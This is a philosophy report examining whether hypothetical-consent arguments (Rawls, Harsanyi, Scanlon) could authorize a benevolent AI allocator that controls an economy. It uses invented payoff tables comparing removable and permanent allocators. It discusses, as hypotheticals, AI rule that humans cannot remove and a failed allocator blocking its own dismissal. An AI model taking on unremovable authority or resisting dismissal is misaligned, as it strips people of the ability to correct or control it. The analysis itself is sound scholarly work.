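# Hypothetical contract arguments for authorizing a benevolent AI allocator

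## What the argument claims and what it would have to prove

A hypothetical contract argument defends an institution by claiming that people would have agreed to it under fair conditions, whether or not anyone ever did. The modern form of the idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. Philosophers have mostly applied it to states, to explain why a government may tax people who never consented to its rule and why those people should pay. Someone who wants an artificial intelligence to decide who gets what in an economy can similarly argue that the system may rightly take charge if rational people, choosing fairly, would put it in charge.

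In this report, an AI allocator is an AI system that decides how an economy's goods, work and income are distributed, and can have its decisions enforced. A program that advises a housing office on which families need flats most urgently is not an allocator, because the officials can ignore it. It would become an allocator for housing if its list determined who moved in and the police removed anyone who moved in without being on it. No country has a full allocator, which would also make enforceable decisions about wages, taxes, hospital places and where factories are built.

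The argument is about a benevolent allocator, one that aims at the good of the people it affects. Whether a particular system has that aim, and how anyone could find out, are separate questions.

Even if an AI system is benevolent and allocates better than any ministry or market, it does not follow that it has a right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests the idea of a superintelligent authority against theories of legitimacy, and uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring such a right from superior knowledge. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbor should eat, but that does not entitle her to control his meals. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* raises a related objection to an argument for replacing ordinary parliaments with legislatures that each handle a single issue. It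 notes that the argument would support decision-making by advanced AI equally well, and objects that the argument leaves out authorization, which a society's autonomy requires for certain decisions. The hypothetical contract is meant to supply this authorization by giving the AI allocator a right to rule that it lacked before.

### The argument in four steps

1. The allocator has certain features: it is benevolent, it allocates well, and it operates on stated terms (people can dismiss it, say, or they cannot).
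2. Rational people in a suitable position would agree to an allocator with those features.
3. When such people would agree to an institution, their hypothetical agreement authorizes it.
4. So their hypothetical agreement authorizes the allocator.

This argument is a reconstruction from standard parts of contract theory, not a quotation from any one defender. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true, and each needs a different kind of support. Step 1 is a factual claim about a machine, which engineers and auditors would have to establish. Step 2 is a prediction about choice under specified conditions, which is a question for decision theory. Step 3 is a moral principle. Testing and modeling have no bearing on it, and a person could accept the first two steps and still reject the conclusion.

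The link between steps 1 and 2 is also weak. The hypothetical agreement is only to a benevolent allocator, so it does not cover a real system that only looks benevolent.

### Kinds of consent

A tenant who signs a lease gives actual consent in words. Tacit consent is also actual, but people give it through conduct. Someone who sits down in a restaurant and orders soup has agreed to pay for it without saying so. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person did not give but would have given under specified conditions. Suppose a pipe bursts while a woman is abroad and out of reach, and the man next door breaks a window to turn off her water. She would have told him to do it if he had been able to reach her. People often confuse tacit and hypothetical consent because neither involves a spoken yes, but only tacit consent requires the person to have done something.

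A defender of the allocator would settle for hypothetical consent mostly because other kinds are so hard to get. In an economy of millions, somebody will refuse to sign, and a majority vote does not amount to consent from the people it outvotes. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying what it provides, for example by holding property under its laws, and that they may leave if they dislike it. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, object that this presupposes somewhere to go. When people cannot function in society without services that AI systems mediate, such as automated tax filing or digital identity checks, their continued use of those services is very little evidence of consent. An allocator in charge of all income would be a harder case still, since anyone who declined its allocations would have no money for food. Hypothetical consent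 avoids both problems because nobody is in a position to withhold it, which is also a reason to be suspicious of it.

### Being justified and having the right to rule

An institution is justified when there are good enough reasons for it to exist. It is legitimate when it has the right to rule particular people and to enforce its decisions on them. For example, a block of flats has good reasons to have a residents' committee, because somebody has to see to the roof and the lifts. The committee of the block across the road may be better run and cheaper, but it has no right to bill these residents. That committee is justified, but it is not legitimate with respect to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the philosopher A. John Simmons makes the same distinction for states, between the moral case for having states in general and the right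 of an actual state to govern.

Authority is the power to create duties in others by giving them directions. In its discussion of Joseph Raz, the encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who sets homework and expects her say-so to give the students a reason to do it. If an uncle recommended the same exercises for the same reasons, he would not create a duty to do them. Raz's account of authority does not rely on a contract. For him, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person would act better on the reasons he already has by following the first person's directions than by relying on his own judgment. On that view, a good enough allocator might gain authority through its performance alone. Rost doubts that this would work for a system far more capable than its subjects, because Raz's account assumes that they can judge how well the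 authority is doing.

An institution can have the right to enforce its decisions without having the power to create duties. Some philosophers hold, for example, that a state may be entitled to issue commands that its citizens have no duty to obey. A defender of the argument therefore has to say whether the conclusion that people's agreement authorizes the allocator means that it may enforce its decisions or, more ambitiously, that people would do wrong to evade them.

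Writers use the word "legitimacy" differently. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its participants believed in it. Chung and Schiff use a similar notion, "subjective legitimacy", meaning a citizen's belief that a system of authority is justified. This report treats that belief as a fact about public opinion rather than as legitimacy, because people can believe in a ruler who has no right to rule them. The belief may still matter a great deal for stability.

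### Hobbes, Locke and Kant

For Hobbes, life without government is so dangerous that it is rational for everyone to authorize a sovereign with absolute power. The contract creates political authority where none existed, and a promise made to a conqueror under threat is as binding as an agreement made at a founding assembly, provided that the sovereign then protects people. Locke, by contrast, held that individuals already have authority over themselves and transfer it to a government by consenting. The government loses its claim to that authority if it oversteps natural law, the moral law that binds people even before there is a state. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant treated the contract as an idea that lawmakers can use to test a law, by asking whether a whole people could have agreed to it. The agreement need never have taken place. A war tax that falls on everyone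 in proportion passes the test, even if many taxpayers think the war is pointless and would vote against it, but a tax that burdens some landowners and exempts others of the same class fails.

Kant's version supports an allocator less than it seems to, though it sounds the most like an argument for one. It requires only that people could have agreed, which is a much weaker condition than step 2's requirement that they would agree. It is also a test of laws, and it assumes that someone is already entitled to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the contract in Hobbes and Locke as an argument for the legitimacy of political authority, and the contract in Rousseau, and perhaps in Kant, as a point of view from which lawmakers and citizens assess laws. Every decision an allocator made could pass Kant's test without this showing that the allocator should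 be the one deciding.

### Contract theory applied to AI

Contract arguments fell out of favor after Kant, until the American philosopher John Rawls revived them in 1971. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice in an "original position," behind a "veil of ignorance." They do not know their place in society, their talents or their convictions, so they cannot tailor the principles to benefit themselves.

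Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applied the device to AI. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked which values AI systems should follow when reasonable people disagree, and who may decide. Gabriel rejected encoding the one true morality, because even someone who had found it could not convince everyone else and would end up imposing it. He considered three fairer procedures. The first starts from principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights. The second uses the principles people would choose behind the veil. The third combines the views people actually hold, by aggregating them or through voting and public discussion.

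Gabriel expects the parties behind the veil to want safe AI and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggests "somewhat more tentatively" that they might insist on opportunities for human control, partly for safety and partly because they value their own freedom. Because they don't know whether they will be rich or poor, they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of that principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people in the world.

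These are informed guesses about the parties' reasoning, not derived results, and Gabriel hedges them accordingly. They still pose a problem for the allocator, because concern for the worst off might favor a benevolent system with wide powers, while concern for human control counts against any system that people cannot dismiss. Gabriel also says that democratic processes can confer legitimacy on decisions about AI, because they show that people have actively endorsed the principles and not merely that the principles are justified. Endorsement makes the principles binding in a way they otherwise would not be, and technologies that make decisions on a national scale may need it. This implies that a choice behind the veil does not by itself provide that endorsement. Gabriel concludes by recommending that we look at all three sources, shared principles, the veil and democratic affirmation, and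 suggests that they could be combined.

Gabriel asks what principles AI should follow, whereas Chung and Schiff, both at Purdue University, ask whether governments' present use of AI meets the standards of contract theory. They set out what five theorists (Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick) each require in terms of explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, and of three forms of legitimacy (following proper procedure, meeting moral standards and being recognized by the governed). In Chung and Schiff's reading, hypothetical consent is central only for Rawls. Hobbes, they say, has an early form of it based mainly on fear, Locke gives it a limited place, and Rousseau wants citizens to actually take part in making the law. Nozick rejects it outright, because the fact that people would agree to an arrangement under imagined conditions gives nobody permission to impose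 it on them. Contract theorists themselves therefore disagree about step 3 of the argument.

Chung and Schiff find that current practice falls short by all five standards, with deficits in accountability, rights protection, participation, fairness and freedom from coercion. They compare the theorists' texts with general features of AI systems, such as opacity and private control, and give brief illustrations. Their result therefore concerns how well the practice fits the theories, and they don't measure any particular program. Their remedy is a hybrid that takes something from each theorist. They propose, for example, that every AI system in public governance should have a named and legally accountable authority behind it, that decisions affecting rights should be reversible, and that citizens should keep practical alternatives to dealing with the system. The last two proposals would be hard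 to reconcile with an allocator that nobody can remove.

Neither paper argues for handing allocation to an AI. The parties in Gabriel's paper choose principles for AI to follow, and Chung and Schiff expressly treat AI systems as channels of political power, not as agents. However, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, favors handing most high-stakes decisions to AI, partly by appeal to what people would want on reflection.

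### What a judge of the argument has to ask

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a general model that fits most social contract theories. In this model, imagined choosers in a specified setting choose a rule, and their choice gives real people reason to comply with it to the extent that they can share the choosers' reasons. The model raises three questions, best taken in order.

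The choosers' decision would depend heavily on the alternatives. Hobbes could claim that everyone would agree to government because the only other option was anarchy. The same people would not all agree if they had to choose between a government that funds the arts and one that does not. Likewise, the choosers would readily pick an AI allocator over economic collapse, but they would be much less likely to pick it over an elected government that takes advice from the same AI.

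The argument has to specify who the choosers are and what they know. Locke's choosers know their own sex and wealth, so on Rawls's reading most of them could rationally sign away their political rights to a small class of men with property. Rawls's veil of ignorance removes that sort of knowledge. But a theorist can also idealize the choosers too much. If perfectly informed choosers turned out to have no religious beliefs, they would see no need to protect religious freedom, and their contract would be of little use to people who do have such beliefs. For an AI allocator, the difficult assumption is that the choosers know it is benevolent. If the theorist guarantees this, their decision is easy. Actual citizens would have the developer's assurances and whatever tests they could run, and it is far from obvious that the hypothetical choosers' agreement should count for them.

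The third question is what follows from the choice. Most contemporary contract theorists treat the imagined agreement as a sign of what people have reason to accept, not as something that binds them like a promise. On that reading, the agreement might show that an allocator is justified. But Step 3 is the claim that the agreement creates a right to rule, and Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract applies to that claim. If the objection holds, a defender who had answered the first two questions would have shown that adopting the allocator is a good idea, but would still need another ground for enforcing its decisions on people who refuse.

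## Working out what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

The second step of the argument is to predict that rational people in a suitable position would agree to a benevolent allocator. Rawls's original position is the best-known account of such a position. An older, rival account comes from economics, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same AI system. Small changes to either account can also reverse its conclusion.

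### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1971), the parties in the original position do not know their own place in society, talents, convictions or attitude to risk, or their society's history and wealth. They do know general facts, such as how markets work, how people tend to behave and that resources are scarce.

Each party wants a good share of what Rawls calls primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. These are useful whatever someone's plans turn out to be. The parties don't envy each other or try to do each other favors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to trustees who each look after one client. The parties all have the same information and motives, so they have nothing to bargain over.

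Rawls gives the parties a short list of conceptions of justice from the history of philosophy. They compare these in pairs until they agree unanimously on one, and their agreement is final. He argues that they would choose his own two principles. One guarantees everyone equal basic liberties. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and permits economic inequalities only when they work to the greatest benefit of the worst off (the "difference principle"). Rawls hoped eventually to make his argument a strict deduction, but conceded that his reasoning fell far short of one.

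### An invented example

Suppose a society has to choose among three economies. Each economy has three positions, and a chooser behind the veil is equally likely to end up in each one. The fictitious figures below measure how well a person's life goes on a single scale.

| Economy | Lowest place | Middle place | Highest place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market with elected redistribution | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
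| Removable allocator, if it works | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Removable allocator, if it fails and people dismiss it | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Permanent allocator, if it works | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Permanent allocator, if it fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each allocator has a 5% chance of failing, meaning it turns out not to be benevolent or not competent enough to help anyone. If the removable allocator fails, people remove it and are left with a damaged economy that they control. Nobody can remove the permanent allocator, but when it works, it does 10 points better than the removable one in every place, say because society does not have to keep officials trained and ready to take over.

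Allowing for the chance of failure, the removable allocator averages 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 68 and the permanent allocator averages 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76. The market still averages 50.

People with the same facts can choose differently if they follow different decision rules. Someone who maximizes expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total, which is the permanent allocator. Someone who follows the maximin rule takes the option whose worst outcome is best. He will choose the market, where the least he can get is 30, because the removable allocator could leave him with 20 and the permanent one with nothing. A more moderate chooser might take the option with the best average among those that cannot leave anyone below 20, which is the removable allocator.

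### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

The classic defense of maximizing expected utility behind the veil of ignorance is Harsanyi (1975), *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. Harsanyi had already used a version of the original position in the 1950s, before Rawls published his, to explain what makes a judgment about society a moral one. A rich man who prefers capitalism because socialism would cost him his fortune is only expressing a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of being anyone in them.

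If a society has *n* members with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, then her expected utility is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. This is the society's average utility, so a rational chooser will pick the society with the highest average.

Harsanyi gives two reasons for making the chances equal. People with no evidence for one possibility over another should treat both as equally likely. Equal chances can also express the moral idea that everybody's interests start out with the same weight.

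Harsanyi also argues that choosers cannot avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between two bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance, even if you never thought about the odds. In Harsanyi's view, a person who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain. In the invented example, an expected-utility maximizer could rationally choose the market over the permanent allocator only if the chance of failure were at least 37.5%, and it is 5%.

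The option with the highest expected utility depends on the chance of failure, *p*. Expected utility is 80 − 80*p* for the permanent allocator, 70 − 40*p* for the removable one, and 50 for the market. The permanent allocator is therefore best when *p* is below 25%, the removable one between 25% and 50%, and the market above that. The removable allocator overtakes the permanent one at 25% because the power of dismissal lowers utility by 10 points when the allocator works but raises it by 30 on average when it fails.

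These thresholds depend on what the numbers mean. Harsanyi uses utilities that economists infer from the risks people are willing to take. The example therefore assumes that people would be indifferent between a guaranteed life at 60 and a gamble with a 75% chance of 80 and a 25% chance of 0. If 0 stands for mass starvation, few people would take that gamble, so 0 is too high. If total failure were worth less than −160 on the same scale, an expected-utility maximizer would choose the removable allocator even at a 5% risk. Someone can therefore be very cautious about permanent AI rule and still maximize expected utility.

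Rawls rejects Harsanyi's assumption that the parties have an equal chance of being anyone in their society. He says that nothing they know about their society supports it, and that people making so grave a decision should want better grounds, particularly as they will have to justify it to their descendants. He also doubts that the average means anything. In an ordinary gamble, one person values all the outcomes by her own aims. Harsanyi's chooser has to value each life by the aims of the person living it, so the average doesn't reflect any single set of aims. Harsanyi replies that we make such comparisons between people all the time. For example, anyone judging whether a fish-heavy menu is fair to the students in a dormitory has to ask how much *they* like fish.

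Rawls's complaint about probabilities applies to the example's one-in-three chance of occupying each place, which comes from ignorance alone. He has no objection to probabilities based on evidence, and the 5% chance of failure would have to come from evidence about AI systems.

### Rawls's three conditions for maximin

Rawls does not think maximin is a good rule in general. He thinks it becomes reasonable when a situation has three features:

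- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- The option that maximin selects guarantees something satisfactory, so that she cares little about gaining more.
- The other options could turn out in ways she could hardly accept.

Rawls illustrates the maximin rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. One decision yields −7, 8 or 12 depending on circumstances, another −8, 7 or 14, and a third 5, 6 or 8. Maximin favors the third because its worst outcome is a gain of $500. Maximizing expected value with equal chances also favors the third, which averages about $633, while the other two average about $433. The table therefore shows how maximin works but gives no reason to prefer it.

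Rawls thinks the original position has all three features to a high degree. The parties know almost nothing about probabilities, his two principles guarantee a decent minimum, and utilitarianism might allow serious losses of liberty for the sake of greater benefits to others. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 2001) gives the point about probabilities only a minor role and bases the argument mainly on how good the guaranteed minimum is and how bad the alternatives could be.

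In the invented economies, these conditions strongly support using maximin to reject the permanent allocator, because a total failure with no way out is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. They give much weaker support for using it to reject the removable allocator. Its worst outcome is 20, against the market's 30, and that is not obviously the difference between a tolerable life and an intolerable one. If 30 means a life of poverty, the market does not guarantee a satisfactory outcome, and people would have good reason to care about the chance of reaching 60. A real defender of the market would have to establish whether 30 is enough to live on decently, which the example leaves open.

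### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's answer

Harsanyi's main objection to maximin is that it makes people ignore probabilities when they shouldn't. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin you should stay in New York, however safe flying is and however much you want the job. By the same reasoning you could never cross a street. Harsanyi accepts that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but only when maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same choice.

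The same problem arises in the AI example. If engineers reduced the chance of failure from 5% to one in a billion, a maximin chooser would still choose the market. If they reduced it to zero, he would switch to the permanent allocator, whose worst outcome would then be 70. Such a small difference in risk seems like a poor reason to change how the whole economy is run.

Harsanyi also objects to the difference principle, the principle of justice that Rawls's parties choose. He imagines a doctor who has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. On his reading, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it should go to the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit more.

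In 1974 Rawls answered that the principle applies to the large institutions of society, not to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi rejected this answer because a country has to decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients they could help most or to the sickest ones, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. An AI allocator would make Rawls's answer harder to use, since the same system would design the health service and decide which patient gets the antibiotic. His answer would give the system no principle for the second job.

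Rawls and Harsanyi disagree less about the decision rule than their reputations suggest. Rawls wrote in 2001 that he had never proposed maximin for all decisions under uncertainty, and that Harsanyi was right to call such a proposal irrational. He described maximin as a rule of thumb that helps the parties identify their fundamental interests. He also allowed that their choice could be described as maximizing a utility function, provided that its shape reflects the needs of free and equal citizens and not people's actual preferences. Such a function might fall steeply below the guaranteed minimum and flatten out above it. Lowering the value of total failure from 0 to below −160 has a similar effect.

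The remaining disagreement is about whether the choice is special enough to call for such caution. The economist Francis Edgeworth thought that self-interested people would accept utility as a standard for policy because their gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls objects that this works only if the decisions are small and fairly independent. When a country drops its tariffs on imported food, for example, its landowners may never recover their position. The gains and losses from an allocator's daily decisions about deliveries and hospital appointments might well even out. But the decision to install an allocator that nobody can remove happens only once, so no later decisions of the same kind can offset the losses. Rawls's objection is stronger here, though it supports caution about the permanent allocator and not maximin in particular.

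### Maximin and the difference principle

People often confuse maximin with the difference principle because both focus on the worst case. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls them "two very different things". Maximin is a rule for decisions under uncertainty, while the difference principle compares institutions by what the worst-off group can expect over a lifetime.

They give opposite results in the example. The lowest place in the market is worth 30. Its expected value is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 58 under the removable allocator and 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 under the permanent one. A person who cares only about the worst off, but weighs the chance of failure by its probability, will therefore choose the permanent allocator. A maximin chooser avoids it because he treats the machine's failure as certain, not out of concern for the poor.

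A defender of the allocator could reject maximin and still accept Rawls's difference principle, and would find that principle rather helpful. The obstacle would be the equal basic liberties, which come first in Rawls's theory.

### What the parties know about the machine

If the parties are told that the allocator is benevolent and competent, the chance of failure is zero and the permanent allocator is the best choice under every rule. It has the best average, the best worst outcome and no outcome below 20. This agreement comes entirely from the stipulation. The power to dismiss the allocator is useful only if the allocator might fail, so parties who have been told it cannot fail have no reason to give up 10 points for that power.

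Rawls's own rules for the parties count against telling them that a machine cannot fail when it can. He says that they should not reason from false premises, and that keeping information from them is different from misinforming them. Hiding someone's class only withholds a fact, whereas a false assurance about the machine misinforms the parties.

The alternative is to give the parties a probability, but it is unclear whether they could have one. Rawls's veil is thick, so the parties do not know what kind of society they live in or what it can build. They could know how often advanced AI systems fail in general, if science had established this, but not the record of a particular system. Harsanyi's veil is thinner. His chooser can know everything about the society and its members except which of them she is, so she could also know what audits of the allocator had found. A defender who wants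 the parties to rely on good evidence about a specific allocator needs something like Harsanyi's veil, which would make it awkward to appeal to the authority of Rawls's.

The word "benevolent" also does not specify the system's goal. Gabriel suggests that AI systems trained to maximize a reward may be easier to align with theories like utilitarianism, which also require maximizing something, than with theories built on rights. An engineer who set out to build a benevolent allocator might therefore end up using Harsanyi's principle for technical reasons. People who had agreed to be governed by Rawls's principle would not have agreed to that.

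### Why Rawls's parties might refuse before counting payoffs

So far the parties have been comparing economies by their payoffs. Rawls's parties might never get that far.

The parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance choose principles rather than rulers. The options Rawls gives them are standards for judging institutions, such as his own two principles or the principle of average utility. "Let this system decide who gets what" is not such a standard, because it does not state what would make the system's decisions just. Rawls leaves the choice of a constitution to a later stage, when delegates know more about their society and must work within the principles already agreed.

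A defender could try to turn the proposal into a principle that allocation should go to an AI system whenever its chance of failure is below 25%. But Rawls excludes conceptions that apply only in certain circumstances from the parties' list of options, because we would want to know what deeper principle picks out those circumstances. Here, 25% is the point at which the permanent allocator stops having the best average, so the deeper principle is average utility, and that is what the parties would really be voting on.

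Another reason is what Rawls calls the priority of liberty. Once a society can give everyone effective basic liberties, the parties will not trade any of them for economic gains. They do not know their own religion or moral convictions, for example, and someone who would risk her freedom to practice her faith for the chance of a higher income does not take that faith seriously. The basic liberties include equal political rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains also support self-respect, because nobody has to be a "passive citizen" who relies on others to protect her interests. Under a permanent allocator, everyone would be a passive citizen in economic matters.

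Rawls's first principle calls for the *greatest* equal liberty, so making everyone equally passive would not satisfy it when both the market and the removable allocator leave people with more liberty. The priority of liberty therefore rules out the permanent allocator much more clearly than the removable one. If people keep the vote and can use it to dismiss the system, they have arguably delegated a task and kept their political liberty. This fits Gabriel's tentative suggestion that parties behind the veil would want opportunities for human control.

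The defender can reply that Rawls treats no single basic liberty as absolute, since the liberties can conflict and a society has to fit them together. Citizens might keep every other political right and lose only their say over distribution. Harsanyi doubts that liberty should have a fixed priority at all. He asks what entitles a philosopher to tell a poor country that no amount of economic development could justify even a small restriction of civil liberties. On his approach, the power to dismiss an allocator has a value that can be weighed against other goods. If the example's figures leave that value out, people would prefer the removable allocator only if the power were worth more than 8 points, the gap between 68 and 76. Some people would value it far more than that and others would barely notice its loss, and neither group is obviously mistaken.

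Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties are making an agreement, which is more demanding than making a choice. Someone who gambles and loses may do whatever she can to recover her position, but someone who has agreed to terms has to live by them. The agreement is permanent, so the parties can only accept principles they expect to be able to honor willingly however things turn out.

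It is hard to see how anyone could promise in good faith to keep supporting a permanent allocator after it had failed and left everybody with nothing. A powerful enough allocator might be able to enforce its decisions without their support, but Rawls wants people to uphold their institutions out of a sense of justice. People would commit to much less under a removable allocator, since the agreement sets out what they may do if it fails.

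The market also creates strains of commitment. A woman who spends her life at 30 may learn that a working allocator would very probably have given her 60 or 70, and she could fairly ask why her representative turned it down because of a 5% risk. Harsanyi similarly argues against Rawls that most people would have a legitimate complaint against ancestors who gave too much weight to the worst position. In this example, even the person in the worst position can complain. So the strains of commitment are a strong reason against the permanent allocator, but they do not show that people would prefer the market to the removable one.

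### How to rig the set-up, and how to notice

Rawls was open about how much depends on the design. He conjectured that for every traditional conception of justice there is some version of the initial situation in which people would choose it. He also said that an argument from the original position always depends on the list of options. The stakes are high, because on his view a bad hypothetical argument can have a perfectly good form. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximizes average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle in the original position even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thinks the slaves cannot refute him by pointing out that no such choice took place. They have to show that the parties would have rejected his principle, and that depends on how the theorist has described the parties. (Whether a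 choice made in ignorance can bind people who have since learned their place is a further question, and part of what is at issue in Dworkin's objection.)

A defender of an AI allocator can adjust the description in many ways. This table uses the same invented figures and shows one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the removable allocator off the list | The permanent allocator has the best average up to a 37.5% chance of failure, instead of 25% |
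| Replace the market with an economic collapse that leaves everyone at 0 | Maximin favors the removable allocator; if that is off the list too, it no longer counts against the permanent one |
| Raise the acceptable minimum from 20 to 25 | The moderate chooser switches from the removable allocator to the market |
| Give the permanent allocator a 15% chance of failure and leave the other at 5% | The two allocators tie at 68 |
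| Let a failed removable allocator block its own dismissal half the time, leaving everyone at 0 | The removable allocator never has the best average, whatever the chance of failure |

The last two changes are the most worrying because they concern assumptions that a theorist could easily overlook. The original example assumes that both allocators are equally likely to fail. But an allocator that cannot be removed might receive less scrutiny and fail more often, or its builders might test it far more thoroughly because they have only one chance. The example also assumes that dismissal works. If dismissal often fails, a formally removable allocator offers little of the protection that made it attractive.

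Some rigging is easy to spot, such as a list of options that contains only an AI allocator and a disaster. In other cases, it helps to ask at what probability the verdict changes, and whether anyone can know that the true probability falls on the side that supports the verdict.

It is harder to say when a theorist has adjusted the original position too much, because every version involves some adjustment. Rawls says one of his main problems is to define it so that the parties can reach a fair agreement and still arrive at principles in the contract tradition, so he designs the procedure partly with the result in mind. His safeguard is that each feature should also express a condition people already find reasonable. The veil passes this test quite well, since most people can see why a judge should not know which side would pay her. A guarantee that the allocator is benevolent does badly, because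 the only obvious reason to include it is that the parties might otherwise refuse to authorize the allocator.

Even honest set-ups of the veil will differ, and better decision theory will not remove all of the differences. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not a technical point. Rawls's model represents people as autonomous and owing each other reciprocity, while Harsanyi's treats everyone's interests impersonally and adds them up. If that is right, "rational people would agree to the allocator" is never a purely factual prediction, because someone must first decide what counts as a fair way of asking them. What people choose behind an imitation veil in experiments is a separate, empirical question.

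## Asking whether anyone could reasonably reject the allocator

Unlike Rawls and Harsanyi, whose choosers don't know who they are, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon lets people know exactly who they are and asks whether any of them has a good enough reason to say no. Someone can do badly even when the average is high, and on Scanlon's view she can object and the others owe her an answer.

### How Scanlon's test works

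In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". Applying this to an AI allocator means asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits someone to install one and enforce its decisions.

Agreement is not informed if it rests on false beliefs about what an act will do, even if those beliefs were reasonable. If a careful audit wrongly cleared an allocator and people accepted it on that basis, their acceptance would not count as informed. Agreement is forced if people give in to threats, or if they have to settle because others can hold out longer. An allocator's owner therefore could not claim unforced agreement from people who had run out of food.

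Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because unusually self-sacrificing people might reasonably accept severe hardship for the greater good even when another rule would spare everyone such hardship. Other people could just as reasonably refuse. So neither a rule nor an allocator should be approved merely because the people it treats worst are generous or docile.

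The test starts from people's real positions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people consider each other's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to one another, whereas Rawls gets the same effect from self-interest and ignorance. Each person objects on her own behalf, not on behalf of a group. Derek Parfit notes that Scanlon also excludes impersonal values as grounds for rejection. An objector therefore has to say what is bad about the allocator for someone who lives under it, not just that the world is better when humans govern themselves.

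Her reasons must also be "generic", meaning reasons that people in her position typically have. These include an interest in controlling what happens to them, but not one man's horror of computers. Finally, we compare her complaint with the complaints that other people would have under the alternatives. We do this one person at a time, so a million small complaints do not add up to a large one. If every alternative would burden someone else much more, she cannot reasonably reject the principle.

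Scanlon agrees with Harsanyi that we would have reason to accept a sound principle whatever our position in society, but he denies that this commits us to the principle with the highest average utility.

### Comparing complaints in the invented economies

Suppose each place in the invented economies holds a third of the population, and switching to an allocator moves some people between places. A cleaner has the lowest place under every system. A landlord has the highest place in the market and would fall to the lowest under either allocator.

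| | Market | Removable, if it works | Removable, if it fails | Removable, expected | Permanent, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 30 | 60 | 20 | 58 | 66.5 |
| Landlord | 70 | 60 | 20 | 58 | 66.5 |

The landlord loses 10 points if the removable allocator works, while the cleaner, who is much worse off to begin with, misses out on 30 if society keeps the market. Nobody loses more than 10 points under the working allocator, since the market never gives anyone more than 70 and the allocator never gives anyone less than 60. Judged by payoffs alone, then, nobody could reasonably reject a working removable allocator, and the cleaner could reasonably reject the market, however many landlords there are.

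Ignoring how many people are affected can also produce odd results. In a variant of the example, the allocator handles one woman's rare illness badly and she falls from 70 to 35. She loses 35 points, while each cleaner gains 30, so her complaint alone could block a change that would help a third of the population. Parfit proposes that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, which would favor the cleaners, because they would be at 30 without the allocator and she would be at 35 with it.

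Parfit also thinks that people must sometimes be able to pool their complaints. In one of his cases, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone will die at 30 unless we help. We can give one person 40 more years, or give her and a million others 5 more years each. Comparing people one at a time favors the 40 years, which Parfit thinks is clearly wrong, though some contractualists accept it. An allocator in charge of a health service would face such choices constantly, so its terms would have to specify whether small complaints can add up.

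The 5% chance of failure raises a further problem, because the size of a complaint depends on when someone makes it. In advance, the cleaner expects to lose 28 points if society keeps the market, and the landlord expects to lose 12 if it doesn't. After a failure, the landlord has dropped from 70 to 20, a loss of 50 points, which is larger than the 30 the cleaner stood to gain.

In 1998 Scanlon favored judging complaints after the fact. But a pedestrian killed by a blameless driver would then have grounds to reject any principle that permits driving. Most contractualists, including Scanlon, now judge risks in advance or combine the two approaches.

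If people judge in advance and would have the same place under both allocators, everyone expects a higher payoff from the permanent one: 66.5 against 58 in the lowest place, 76 against 68 in the middle and 85.5 against 78 in the highest. This is awkward for critics of permanent AI rule, because nobody's expected payoff gives them a reason to prefer the removable allocator.

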